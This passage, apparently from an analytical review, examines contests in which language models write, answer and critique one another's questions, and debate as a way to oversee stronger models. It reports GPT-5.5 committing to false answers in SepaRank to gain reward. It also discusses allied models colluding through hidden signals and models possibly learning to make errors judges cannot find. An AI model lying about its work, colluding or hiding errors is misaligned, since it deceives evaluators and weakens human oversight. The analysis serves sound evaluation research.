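The choice of verifier will matter more as models improve, as will the choice of Ask-E's cross-check solver. If a new contestant is the only one to solve a hard problem, a weaker verifier may reject its correct answer, and the contestant's rating would suffer on the problems that set it apart. The Token Games avoids this by using a Python function that accepts any correct answer, but this limits it to problems that a short program can check. Xu and colleagues suggest that later versions of MathDuels could verify whole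 proofs instead of final answers, to reward sound reasoning as well as correct results.

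## Judging answers that nobody can check in full

The Token Games and MathDuels rely on short answers that a program or other models can check. But mathematicians mostly want proofs, and a very strong model could write one that is too long or difficult for any available judge to check in full. Marro and colleagues designed their contest, critique-resilient benchmarking, for this situation. In it, people rule only on specific alleged errors.

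### One false lemma in a long proof

Suppose a model writes a 50-page proof. On page 12 it states a lemma, an intermediate result that the rest of the proof relies on. The lemma is that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The first values are 41, 43, 47 and 53, and the pattern holds for the first 40 numbers, so a tired reader might let it pass. A critic then objects that the lemma fails at n = 40:

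40² + 40 + 41 = 1681 = 41 × 41

Anyone who can multiply can confirm this without reading the other 49 pages. Marro and colleagues call such evidence a witness, meaning a specific sign of an error that a judge can check by looking at a small part of the answer. A witness can also be a test that a program fails, a line of algebra that doesn't follow from the one before, or two statements that contradict each other.

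Errors in real proofs by models can be just as compact. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. The solution shows that a set of numbers can't contain both d and −d, but later assumes that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second, so the step is invalid. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that one wrong claim can invalidate a proof even if everything after it is locally valid.

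A false lemma invalidates any proof that relies on it, but the theorem may still be true. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later disclosed an error. In one, the authors corrected a lemma and the main results still held. In another, a lemma's proof was wrong, and the authors no longer knew whether their main result was true.

### What counts as correct

Marro and colleagues call an answer critique-resilient if a given set of critics, within a fixed budget, fails to produce evidence of an error that a judge confirms. In their contest, such an answer counts as correct.

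Under this standard, a confirmed witness proves that the answer has an error, provided the judge made no mistake, but the lack of one shows only that these critics found nothing. How reassuring that is depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with. Suppose critics expose 60% of wrong answers and never reject a right one. If 80% of all answers are right, then 91% of the answers that survive are right. If only 20% are right, then 38% of those that survive are right. Surviving criticism is therefore the weakest evidence on the hardest questions, which are the ones the contest is meant to judge.

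Marro and colleagues accept that future critics may refute an answer that today's critics could not. They see this as an advantage, because researchers can run stronger critics on the old questions and update the ratings without writing a new test.

### How a round works

Each round has a question writer and a solver.

1. The writer submits a question with its own full answer. Every other model can attack either one, and a single upheld objection removes the question.
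2. The solver answers the question, or gives up and loses the round.
3. The writer either accepts the solver's answer, which gives the solver the win, or alleges a specific error.
4. The two models debate the allegation for up to five turns each. Either can concede early.
5. All the other models vote. A unanimous vote is final. If they disagree, people read the allegation, the witness and the debate, and decide.

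A critic can make three types of claim. It can claim that the solver's answer is incorrect, by pointing to a specific error. It can claim that the answer is obscure, because it leaves out something a judge would need in order to check it. Or it can claim that the question is ill-posed, for example because it has two reasonable readings with different answers. If either claim about the answer succeeds, the solver loses. If the claim about the question succeeds, the question is dropped and nobody scores.

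The rule about obscurity stops a solver from winning with a proof that nobody can follow. It also means that a correct proof can lose if it is badly explained. The judges rule only on the allegation. If the writer of the allegation points to the wrong line of a proof that has an error elsewhere, the allegation fails and the solver wins.

### From rounds to ratings

Marro and colleagues turn the results into ratings with a version of the usual formula:

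P(solver wins) = σ(β − α − δ)

As before, σ turns a difference into a chance of success. β is the solver's strength, α is the writer's strength, and δ is how much harder this question is than the writer's typical question. If β is 2, α is 1 and δ is 0.5, the difference is 0.5 and the solver should win 62% of the time. If the same writer produces an easier question, with a δ of −0.5, the difference rises to 1.5 and the solver's chance to 82%.

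The writer's strength combines two skills, writing hard questions and spotting errors in the answers. Marro and colleagues considered rating these skills separately but couldn't distinguish them from the results. An answer can stand because the question was easy or because the writer missed an error, and the recorded result is the same. A model that writes hard questions but overlooks mistakes will therefore be rated too low as a writer, and the solvers it faces will be rated too high.

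### The experiment

Eight models took part, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 of 2022 to its GPT-5.2 of December 2025. Each wrote one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics, and the other seven attempted it, which produced 352 questions and 2,464 answers. The published samples look like exercises for graduate students. One, written by Claude 4.5 Opus, is to find the singular points and the genus of the curve y³ = x⁵ − x⁴.

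Writers had up to five attempts to produce a question that survived the first step. The four strongest models managed it in every field, while GPT-3.5 managed it in only eight. That left 271 questions and 1,897 rounds:

| What happened | Rounds |
|---|---|
| The writer accepted the answer | 1,201 |
| The writer alleged an error | 618 |
| The solver gave no answer | 78 |

The model judges settled all but 44 of the allegations. People ruled on those 44 and on 17 claims about the questions or the writers' own answers. They also ruled on 125 claims from preliminary trials and earlier attempts at writing questions. If the roughly 90 hours of human judging covered all 186 claims, each took about half an hour on average.

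To test the ratings, Marro and colleagues repeatedly fitted them to four fifths of the questions and predicted the results on the rest. The predictions were right 92.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for always predicting that the solver would win.

That is a low bar, because the models differed widely in ability. Marro and colleagues later had GPT-5.4, a stronger model, mark the answers. It judged 97% to 99% of the answers from the four strongest models correct, but only 16% to 45% of those from the other four. On those figures, always betting on the four strong models and against the four weak ones would have been right about 82% of the time. The ratings do better than this rule and correlate with scores on mathematics competitions. But the four strongest models got nearly everything right and received similar ratings, so the experiment mostly separated strong models from weak ones. It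 also used questions that a specialist could still check in full.

Marro and colleagues also tested whether the final judge has to be as capable as the competing models. They replaced the human judges with each of the eight models in turn and recalculated the solvers' ratings. At most, two adjacent solvers swapped places in the ranking. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the ranking did not change.

This is not strong evidence that weak judges are good enough, because people had decided only 44 of the 1,897 rounds, or 2.3%. A new judge could change very few results, and even one who chose at random might have left the ranking almost intact.

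### Errors that the critics miss

Only the writer critiques a solver's answer, while the writer's own answer has to hold up to criticism from seven other models. Nearly two thirds of all rounds ended with the writer accepting the solver's answer, which no other model or person checked during the contest.

Marro and colleagues looked for missed errors by comparing surviving answers to the same question. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. The rate was 15% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. This suggests that few mistakes made by only one strong model went undetected. But the comparison can't detect a mistake that both answers share, because it doesn't make them contradict each other.

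Gorbett and colleagues measured how many errors such a check can miss. They asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. When two models both accepted a false claim in their written answers, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. In the rest, at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers were consistent and the check did not reveal the error.

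Shared blind spots also make extra critics less useful. Suppose two critics each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same 9% of errors. If the correlation between their misses is 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues found for written answers, both will miss the same 14%. The same problem affects panels of judges. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. If six judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all six will be wrong together on one claim in a million. If the six are worth only two independent judges, that rises to one in a hundred.

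Critics probably miss much more in research mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 16 proofs that AI systems had written for First Proof, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read each proof whole, and 66% when it first rewrote the proof as self-contained pieces and checked each one separately. This supports the idea that local checking is easier, though GPT-5.5 still missed a third of the errors.

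Giving the same critic more attempts may not help much. Repeated readings of the whole proof turned up almost no further errors, while repeated checks of the pieces raised the share from 66% to 71%. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 olympiad proofs that all had critical errors, and taking the majority of five verdicts didn't fix the problem.

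### Errors that aren't there

A contest also needs judges who can reject false allegations. In the tests on First Proof, about a quarter of the errors that GPT-5.5 alleged didn't match anything the referees reported.

Under the contest's rules, the solver wins if the writer accepts the answer or if the judges reject the error the writer alleges. A writer that cared only about winning would therefore allege an error in every answer. The models in the experiment behaved more honestly. They accepted about two thirds of the answers, and the judges upheld about 96% of the errors they alleged. A judge who upheld every allegation would have been right nearly every time, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the judges would handle many plausible but false allegations.

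This also affects a comparison from which Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. GPT-5.4 marked only 16% of GPT-3.5's answers correct, yet agreed with 95% of its critiques. But the published scores are consistent with a sample in which almost every critique claimed an error. If so, the 95% shows that GPT-3.5 was usually right when it claimed an error, but doesn't show how many errors it missed.

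The human verdicts are not a fully independent check either, because the people who judged could use any tool, including language models. If a person consults a model that makes the same mistake as the model judges, the person may agree with them for that reason alone. Researchers could test this by having some people judge the same claims without AI.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted subtle errors in them, such as a lemma applied without justification. Two experts marked the 48 altered solutions out of seven, and their marks were within a point of each other on 85% of them. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

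Giving a mark out of seven is harder than ruling on one alleged error, so these results don't show that models would fail as judges in the contest. They raise more concern about critics, who have to find an error before anyone can rule on it. If developers trained models to win such contests, the models might learn to make errors that are hard to find or to explain to a judge. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that the contest could then give false assurance about what a model can do.

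### Debate as a way to supervise stronger models

The contest borrows from a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who suggested that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two such systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. To see why this might work, suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a million-step calculation. They compare their results at the halfway point to find which half contains their first disagreement, then split that half in the same way. After 20 splits, only one step is left, and the judge can check it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the main theoretical result. If the debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only fairly quick computations (in polynomial time) can settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems thought to include many that such a judge could not solve alone.

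Actual debaters and judges do less well. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge did less of its own checking when a critic was added. With one judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that involved any such checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%.

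A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals didn't help, so Marro and colleagues may not need debates of up to five turns a side. The format could matter more than the length. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did about 6% better when two models worked through their disagreements step by step than when the models debated, while stronger judges did slightly worse with the step-by-step format.

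Weak models may also be poor stand-ins for people as judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had models debate little-known topics in science and technology, and about half the judges started with a false belief. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. Most of the weaker model judges showed no comparable gain, and some became less accurate. A test with GPT-3.5 as the judge therefore can't establish how people would do in its place.

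### Fields without witnesses

The judges in Carro and colleagues' study mostly had to decide which debater to believe about facts they didn't know. But a judge can confirm a counterexample to a lemma without trusting anyone. Marro and colleagues limit their method to fields where wrong answers usually have flaws that a judge can confirm in this way, and they tested it only in mathematics.

Some errors can't be proven briefly. If a computer search through billions of cases gives the wrong total, a critic may have to repeat the whole search to show that it's wrong. The critic could instead object that the answer is obscure, but that objection would work equally well against a correct total.

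Elsewhere the problem is more common. A doctor's diagnosis can be wrong even though every step of the reasoning was sensible, and only a later test will reveal the error. A policy report can get each fact right and still give too much weight to a minor consideration. In such cases a critic can say the conclusion is wrong but can't point to a line that proves it.

Some answers in these fields contain errors that a judge could check. For example, an experiment's design may overlook another possible cause of its result, which a critic can name. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate could break a vague judgment into objections like this, but they tested debate only on code and logic puzzles, where a program could confirm who was right.

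## Unfair questions and scoring without a judge

A contest that rewards question writers when solvers fail also rewards questions that nobody could answer. *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What number am I thinking of?" The best model is no more likely to answer this correctly than the worst. The paper proposes a contest called SepaRank, whose scoring is meant to make such questions worthless without anyone having to judge them.

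### Six ways to defeat a solver unfairly

| Trick | Example | Best available guard |
|---|---|---|
| A private secret | "What number am I thinking of?" | A fresh copy of the writer, without its notes, has to find the answer |
| A calculation that is easy to do and hard to undo | Find the two large primes whose product is this number | The same test with a fresh copy |
| A random or ambiguous answer | Flip a coin | Another model answers several times, and the question is dropped if its answers differ |
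| A false stated answer | A puzzle whose official solution doesn't work | A program checks the solution, or critics attack it |
| A bundle of small questions | Are all 40 of these statements true? | Each part is scored separately |
| A signal between allies | An odd phrase that tells one company's models to answer yes | Writers stay anonymous, and testers compare results within and between companies |

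The secret number is a private-information question, meaning that it is hard only because the writer knows something the solver doesn't. The question about the two primes is similar, since the writer can multiply them in a moment but the solver has to find them from their product. If the primes are large enough, no known method on an ordinary computer will do that in a reasonable time.

A fresh copy of the writer, like the solver, doesn't have the writer's notes, so if it fails too, the difficulty may have come from the notes. This test can miss an unfair question, because a model may pick the same secret number every time, and its copy will then guess it. The test can also flag a question that is fair but very hard, because people often write good problems by starting from the answer, and a copy without that answer may fail.

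Ask-E's cross-check is meant to block questions that ask a model to flip a coin, but some would get through. If every model answered like a fair coin, the three cross-check answers would agree a quarter of the time, and exactly one of the two solvers would then match them half the time, so the trick would succeed in one session in eight. But a model asked to flip a coin may say "heads" every time. If the cross-check model did this while the solvers answered at random, the trick would succeed in half of all sessions, more often than the best writer succeeded honestly. Pratt and colleagues saw no such cheating but accept that subtler versions are possible.

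Ambiguous questions can also pass this filter, because the cross-check model may interpret them the same way each time. The critics that Marro and colleagues use can get such a question removed only if they identify the defect, such as contradictory conditions or an undefined term. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) measures how well questions separate skilled people from computers, and lowers a question's score if the most skilled people disagree about the answer. This works only while there are people skilled enough to answer the questions.

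False answers are easiest to catch when a program can test them. In The Token Games, Grok 4.20 wrote a puzzle that required a value equal to zero that gives a negative result when 1 is divided by it. Its own answer was negative zero, which works under the usual standard for computer arithmetic. But Python raises an error on any division by zero, so the puzzle has no solution. Grok lost the point because its answer failed the test, but without that check it would have won the point against any opponent.

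MathDuels has no such program. Xu and colleagues cap a writer's credit at the average difficulty of the problems the writer answered correctly. If that average is 1600 and a problem with a wrong stated answer is rated 2000, the problem counts as 1600. A writer therefore neither gains nor loses by guessing.

Bundles, which require a solver to judge many statements and get every one right, are the mildest of the six. Suppose one solver judges 99% of simple statements correctly and another 95%. A single statement hardly distinguishes them, but their chances of judging 40 statements without a mistake are 67% and 13%. Bundling turns a small difference in care into a large difference in results. Han and colleagues think this may be a legitimate way to make a question harder, and they didn't see any model use bundles. Bundling also has a limit, because with 200 statements the better solver succeeds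 only 13% of the time and the other almost never.

### Cryptography in The Token Games

The strongest puzzle writers in The Token Games favoured topics that suit the first two tricks. Henniger and Poesia had a small model label the puzzles by topic, and it labelled 48.3% of GPT-5.4's puzzles as hashing and 50.7% of GPT-5.5's as cryptography. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The string is quick to compute, but with a good hash function, the only practical way to recover the text is to guess it.

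The three smaller models that attempted the puzzles outside the duels solved 72% of them overall, but only 36% of those labelled hmac, a method of authenticating messages with a hash and a secret key. They solved 45% of the cryptography puzzles and 94% of those about manipulating digits.

The subject may explain less of this than it seems to. Across all subjects, the same models solved only 34% of GPT-5.5's puzzles and a smaller share of GPT-5.4's. If GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 wrote most of the hmac puzzles, those puzzles were no harder than the others they wrote.

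Henniger and Poesia's main reply to the worry about fairness is that 95.0% of valid puzzles were solved either by the opponent or by the writer working afresh, without its notes. But most of these are puzzles that the opponent solved, and nobody suspects those of being unfair. It is more informative to look only at the puzzles that beat the opponent. The published counts imply the following:

| Writer | Valid puzzles that beat the opponent | Solved by the writer working afresh |
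|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 273 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 241 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 431 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 205 | 64% |
| All 18 entries | 2,090 | 77% |

About a quarter of the puzzles that won a point were too hard for even their own writer to solve without its notes. GPT-5.4 wrote 7% of the valid puzzles but about a fifth of the unsolved ones. Henniger and Poesia take this as a sign of real difficulty, since the unsolved puzzles come mostly from the strongest writers. But strong writers might also be better at hiding information. The result for GPT-5.5 is more reassuring, because half its puzzles involve cryptography, yet it could nearly always solve them again from scratch.

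This may be because the models couldn't run code. Working out a standard hash by hand takes well over a thousand exact operations, so a writer can't easily invent a secret and state its hash, but it can use a hash it remembers. GPT-5.5 based one puzzle on the first block of Bitcoin transactions. A solver that didn't remember the answer would have to search about four billion numbers for it, but Claude Opus 4.7 remembered it. In another puzzle, GPT-5.5 hid the word "password" behind a letter substitution and a published test example for a hashing method, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the example.

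Henniger and Poesia argue that memorised constants are usually a poor choice, because the opponent may have memorised them too. The writer can also misremember them, as GPT-5.5 did when it lost a point by getting one digit of a 64-digit constant wrong.

Some of these puzzles don't depend on a hash. GPT-5.4 hid a factoring problem in six lines of code, and the intended factor was 2¹²⁷ − 1, a well-known 39-digit prime. Grok 4.20 failed to find it, although a solver that tried famous primes could have succeeded. Such puzzles test knowledge and some cunning, so excluding them all would be wrong. But if writers could run code, they could hash a random string and produce an impossible puzzle in one line. The contest's rules would then need to include the test with a fresh copy.

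Shared memories might also help models from the same company solve one another's puzzles. Henniger and Poesia found no sign of this. After they adjusted for the strength of each writer and solver, coming from the same company multiplied the odds of a solution by 1.03, which raised the chance of a solution by about half a percentage point. When they shuffled the company labels at random, they got an effect at least as large 87% of the time.

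This is good evidence that models don't accidentally give relatives a large advantage. It provides little evidence about deliberate signals, because a writer in these duels scores only when its opponent fails and so has no reason to help it.

### Rewarding disagreement

SepaRank removes the reward for simply defeating a solver. The writer asks a yes-or-no question and privately commits to an answer. Several solvers then report their probability that the committed answer is yes. The further apart these reports are, the larger the writer's reward.

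The measure of spread is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose five solvers report 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.58. Three reports are 0.32 above it and two are 0.48 below it, so the variance is

(3 × 0.32² + 2 × 0.48²) / 5 = 0.154

According to *measuring intelligence beyond human*, a summary of the paper, the actual reward is four times the variance, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

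Each solver's score is its Brier loss, the squared difference between the probability it reported and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. If the committed answer is yes, a solver that reported 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 and one that reported 0.1 has a loss of 0.81. *FireWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark on fire behaviour, uses the same formula to test whether models' confidence matches their results. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) uses a version that runs from 0 to 2, so Brier scores from different studies are not always comparable.

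The Brier loss is useful here because solvers do best by reporting what they believe. If a solver believes yes is 70% likely, its expected loss is 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.5, and 0.30 if it reports 1.

A question that only its writer can answer should therefore earn the writer nothing. If the question is whether the writer is thinking of an odd number, sensible solvers all report 0.5. Their reports have zero variance, and each solver loses 0.25, so none gains an advantage over the others. The same is true of a question about the prime factors of a huge number if no solver can find them. Very easy questions also earn the writer almost nothing, because every solver reports nearly the same thing.

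This protection has two gaps:

| Situation | Reports | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A secret, with sensible solvers | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| A secret, with one overconfident solver | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.032 |
| A secret that two allies know | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.060 |
| A question that splits the solvers | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.154 |

Question writers gain slightly from using secrets when solvers are overconfident. Han and colleagues assume that stronger models are at least as well calibrated as weaker ones, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often things turn out true at least as closely. They propose choosing strong models more often as solvers, which would reduce the problem and encourage writers to write questions that distinguish between the best models.

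Better calibration wouldn't stop allied models from colluding. If two solvers understand a signal hidden in a question, the writer earns a reward and those two lose nothing, while every other solver loses 0.25. SepaRank therefore gives related models a reason to help one another, which a duel does not. Keeping writers anonymous would help only if a model couldn't recognise a related model's style.

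### What eleven models did

Han and colleagues tested 11 models from five companies in two types of game. In one, the model writing the question produced a Python program that returns 0 or 1 and committed to one of those values. In the other, it asked a question in ordinary language. They ran ten games of 20 rounds for each type. In every round, each model wrote one question and five others answered it, for a total of 2,200 questions per type. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings and couldn't use tools.

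Each round, Han and colleagues compare a model's reward as a writer and its average loss as a solver with the other models'. They weight the two equally and sum the results over the game. GPT-5.5 came first and GPT-5.4 second in both types of game, and GPT-4o-mini came last. GPT-5.5 clearly led GPT-5.4 in the program games, but the difference in the question games could easily have been due to chance.

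GPT-4o-mini was overconfident: it favoured the wrong answer 40% of the time but stayed confident, so its average loss was 0.388. Its loss would have been lower if it had reported 0.5 on every question.

In the program games, Han and colleagues could run each program and compare its result with the writer's commitment. The two matched 87% of the time, and this rate didn't change as the games went on. Some mismatches were probably mistakes, since the writers couldn't run their programs. But GPT-5.5, the top scorer, was also the least honest. According to the summary, 41% of its commitments were false. If so, it made more than a quarter of all the false commitments, though it wrote only one eleventh of the programs.

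GPT-5.5 often reused a program with the opposite commitment, which is hard to explain as a mistake. One such program relied on NaN, a Python value that doesn't equal itself. A list containing NaN does equal itself, because Python first checks whether both lists hold the same object. GPT-5.5 committed to the true result in one game and the false result in another.

Claude Opus 4.8 did almost the reverse. Its commitments were true 97.5% of the time, and 92% of its programs contained comments, many of which explained the calculation step by step. Solvers therefore tended to agree on the answer, and Opus scored low as a writer. It had the third-lowest loss as a solver but finished fifth overall in the program games.

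False commitments earned 2.4 times as much as true ones. Han and colleagues suggest that lying creates disagreement between solvers who trust the program and solvers who expect a trick. But a lie can't cause disagreement on its own question, because solvers report their probabilities before they learn the commitment. Earlier lies could make them doubt a writer. Or difficult programs might cause both more disagreement among solvers and more mistakes by writers, in which case lying didn't increase what writers earned.

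A successful lie does help the writer directly in another way, by making its rivals look worse as solvers. Suppose a solver reads a program correctly and gives the true result a probability of 0.95. It loses 0.0025 if the writer was honest and 0.9025 if the writer lied. The writer doesn't have to answer its own question, so it avoids this loss.

### Reasoning, prediction or deception

Some questions in the ordinary-language games have definite answers. One was "Does France share a land border with Brazil?" (It does, because French Guiana is part of France.) Others aren't about the world. One of these made the writer wrong whether it committed to yes or no. It asked whether exactly one of two statements was true: that 2 + 2 = 5, and that the writer had committed to "no" on this question. If the writer committed to no, the second statement is true, so the correct answer is yes. If it committed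 to yes, both statements are false, so the correct answer is no.

Another question was whether the solver's player name was on a list of five names. Suppose two of the five solvers are on the list, and all five take the question literally and answer with 99% confidence. The variance is 0.23, about 1.5 times that in the example where the solvers split three to two. The writer would earn a high reward for a question that any model could answer about itself.

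In an additional experiment, models could reason at length and see who had written each question. GPT-5.5 identified the real task as predicting the writer's commitment. It inferred from earlier questions that the writer, under the name Judy, answered such questions for itself, and it responded accordingly. Kimi K2.7 identified a writer that committed to "yes" whether it asked if the year was 2025 or 2026. Qwen 3.7-Max reported 0.5 to limit its losses against a writer that had denied that 2 + 2 equals 4.

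Predicting writers seems to have mattered in the main experiment too. If 13% of commitments are false, a solver that reads every program perfectly but can't tell which commitments are false does best by giving the program's true result a probability of 0.87 every time. Its average loss is then 0.113. Opus 4.8's loss was lower, at 0.095 according to the summary. Unless the false commitments were unevenly distributed in its favour, Opus must have been partly able to predict which commitments would be false.

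Han and colleagues might not see this as a flaw. They argue that separating a group of models requires understanding what the others know and intend, and they expect this ability to correlate with general intelligence. SepaRank's rankings do broadly agree with those of ordinary benchmarks. But someone choosing a model to check engineering calculations would want to know whether it won by calculating well or by lying about its programs.

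SepaRank's scores can't show why some solvers did better than others. Suppose three solvers report 0.9, two report 0.1, and the committed answer is yes. The three may have been better at arithmetic, or better at guessing the writer's habits. The reports and the committed answer are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only those numbers has to give the same scores.

Comparing results across many questions would help identify some of the unfair ones. A question probably measures some ability if strong solvers usually take the same side, and probably doesn't if they are scattered across both sides, as they would be on a question about player names. A contest could reward writers only for disagreements in which strong solvers mostly take one side, without asking anyone for the right answer. This takes less work than the similar check in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, which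 treats disagreement among skilled people as a warning. But it can't distinguish reasoning from predicting opponents if the same models are best at both, and it could reward a signal among allies if they are also the strongest solvers.

The remedy is simple for programs. Han and colleagues already run each program to measure honesty, so they could score solvers against its actual result and give no credit for a false commitment. Solvers would then have to work out what the program does, and the writer's habits would hardly matter. For questions in ordinary language, someone would have to decide the true answer, which SepaRank was designed to avoid.

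## Whether writing hard questions shows ability

All of these formats give models credit for the questions they write, which makes sense only if writing good questions is itself a test of ability (premise 4). Pratt and colleagues defend a strong version of this premise, in which a model that can consistently write questions at a given frontier must be more capable than that frontier. The weak version is only that models that write good questions also tend to be good at answering them.

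The weak version would make question writing a useful test, since many tests measure one thing as a sign of another. But only the strong version would let testers conclude from a model's questions alone that the model has passed a level of ability nobody can test directly.

### The case for the strong version

Pratt and colleagues argue, roughly, that a writer who aims a question between two solvers' abilities has to judge how hard it is, which requires understanding the steps that lead to the answer. Anyone who understands those steps could answer the question, so they conclude that the writer must have the solver's skill as well as the skill of judging difficulty.

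But a writer can also find out how hard a question is by trying it on the solvers, as Gemini seems to have done in Ask-E's sample session. And it can understand a solution it couldn't have found, because it started from the answer and built the question around it. In The Token Games, writers couldn't solve about a quarter of their own point-winning puzzles once they no longer had their notes.

Even if the reasoning holds, a writer that can answer its own calibrated question is probably better than the weaker solver but may be no better than the stronger one.

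Ask-E's results don't settle the matter, because even its strongest solver, Gemini 3 Flash, is weaker than its best question writer. A better test would give a small writer, such as Qwen3.5-4B, two clearly better solvers. If the strong version is right, the small writer should almost never hit the target except by luck. Qwen3.5-4B wrote calibrated questions in 27.2% of its sessions, but it could have done so without succeeding against any pair of better solvers. Pratt and colleagues put 12 of the 20 solvers at or below its level, so at most 28 of the 190 pairs consist of two better solvers. The released sessions should show whether it succeeded against any of them.

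### A hard test from a weaker writer

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, had a fairly cheap model write a test whose hardest questions defeat much stronger ones. Each question is a sequence to continue, such as

H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N, ...

These are the first letters of the chemical symbols in order of atomic number, so the next five are M, A, S, P, S. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash writes the rule first and then applies it, so it has the answer before the solver sees the question.

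Some sequences have more than one reasonable continuation. The sequence a, b, b, c, c could continue with c if the nth letter of the alphabet appears n times, or with d if every letter after a appears twice. The procedure either shows more terms until the intended rule is clearly simpler than any other rule that fits, or drops the sequence.

It then estimates the difficulty with a small reference model, Qwen3-14B. The reference model doesn't have to solve the sequence unaided. It gets a hint, such as "chemical elements", and has to produce the right continuation. The difficulty is the cost of the cheapest hint that works:

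difficulty in bits = −log₂(probability of the hint, given the visible terms) + log₂(tokens used)

Suppose the reference model gives a hint a probability of 1 in 1,024 and needs 512 tokens to use it. The difficulty is 10 + 9 = 19 bits. Someone who tried hints in order of probability would need at most 1,024 of them. At 512 tokens each, the search would take at most 2¹⁹ tokens, or about half a million, and each extra bit of difficulty would double that limit.

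Of 151 sequences, 51 passed all the checks, and 12 models attempted them. The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79 overall and −0.65 for the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the fitted curves, Gemini 3.6 Flash's chance of success falls below one third at a difficulty of 168 bits, and GPT-5.6 Sol's at 190 bits. The hardest sequence is 380 bits.

So a model can write questions that it can't answer itself and that a better model mostly can't answer either, although a question with a wrong answer in the key would also look hard. The number of bits can help pick a sequence that one model will probably get right and another probably won't, without testing either model on it first. By the fitted curves, GPT-5.6 Sol has about a 71% chance of getting a 120-bit sequence right, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 has about a 22% chance.

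This undermines the idea that a writer must understand a question's solution to know how hard it is. It doesn't fully refute the strong version, because Gemini 3.6 Flash is better than Claude Haiku 4.5. Hernández-Orallo hasn't shown that a writer can reliably separate two models better than itself. The best models in the test are close together, and few sequences are at the hard end. Much of the aiming also comes from the procedure he designed, not from Gemini, so anyone who scores models as question writers would need to control which procedures they can use.

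### How closely writing and solving go together

There is much more evidence for the weak version. Most of it consists of rank correlations:

| Contest | Score | Compared with | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Token Games | Writing | Solving in the same contest | 18 | 0.81 |
| The Token Games | Writing | ARC-AGI | 13 | 0.90 |
| The Token Games | Writing | SWE-Bench Pro | 14 | 0.57 |
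| The Token Games | Solving | SWE-Bench Pro | 14 | 0.80 |
| MathDuels | Writing | Solving in the same contest | 19 | 0.59 |
| SepaRank | Writing and solving | Average of other benchmarks | 11 | 0.94 |
| Critique-resilient benchmarking | Answering | Three mathematics competitions | 8 | 0.82–0.85 |

Models that write good questions in The Token Games also do well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples on coloured grids. Question-writing ability is much less closely related to performance on the programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

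The high figures in the last two rows are weaker evidence than they look. SepaRank's 0.94 is for a score that counts writing and solving equally. The 0.82 to 0.85 that Marro and colleagues report is for answering alone, so it doesn't show whether good question writers are good solvers.

The rules of The Token Games also create part of the link between solving and writing. A writer that can't solve its own puzzle loses the point, so weak solvers tend to score poorly as writers. MathDuels keeps a problem whose stated answer is wrong if the other models can establish the right one, and its correlation is lower, at 0.59. GPT-5.4 is the best solver there but the second-best writer, and the weakest of the 19 solvers, Gemini 3 Flash with little reasoning, ranks eighth as a writer. With so few models, the margin of error on that correlation runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, so the two contests may not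 really differ.

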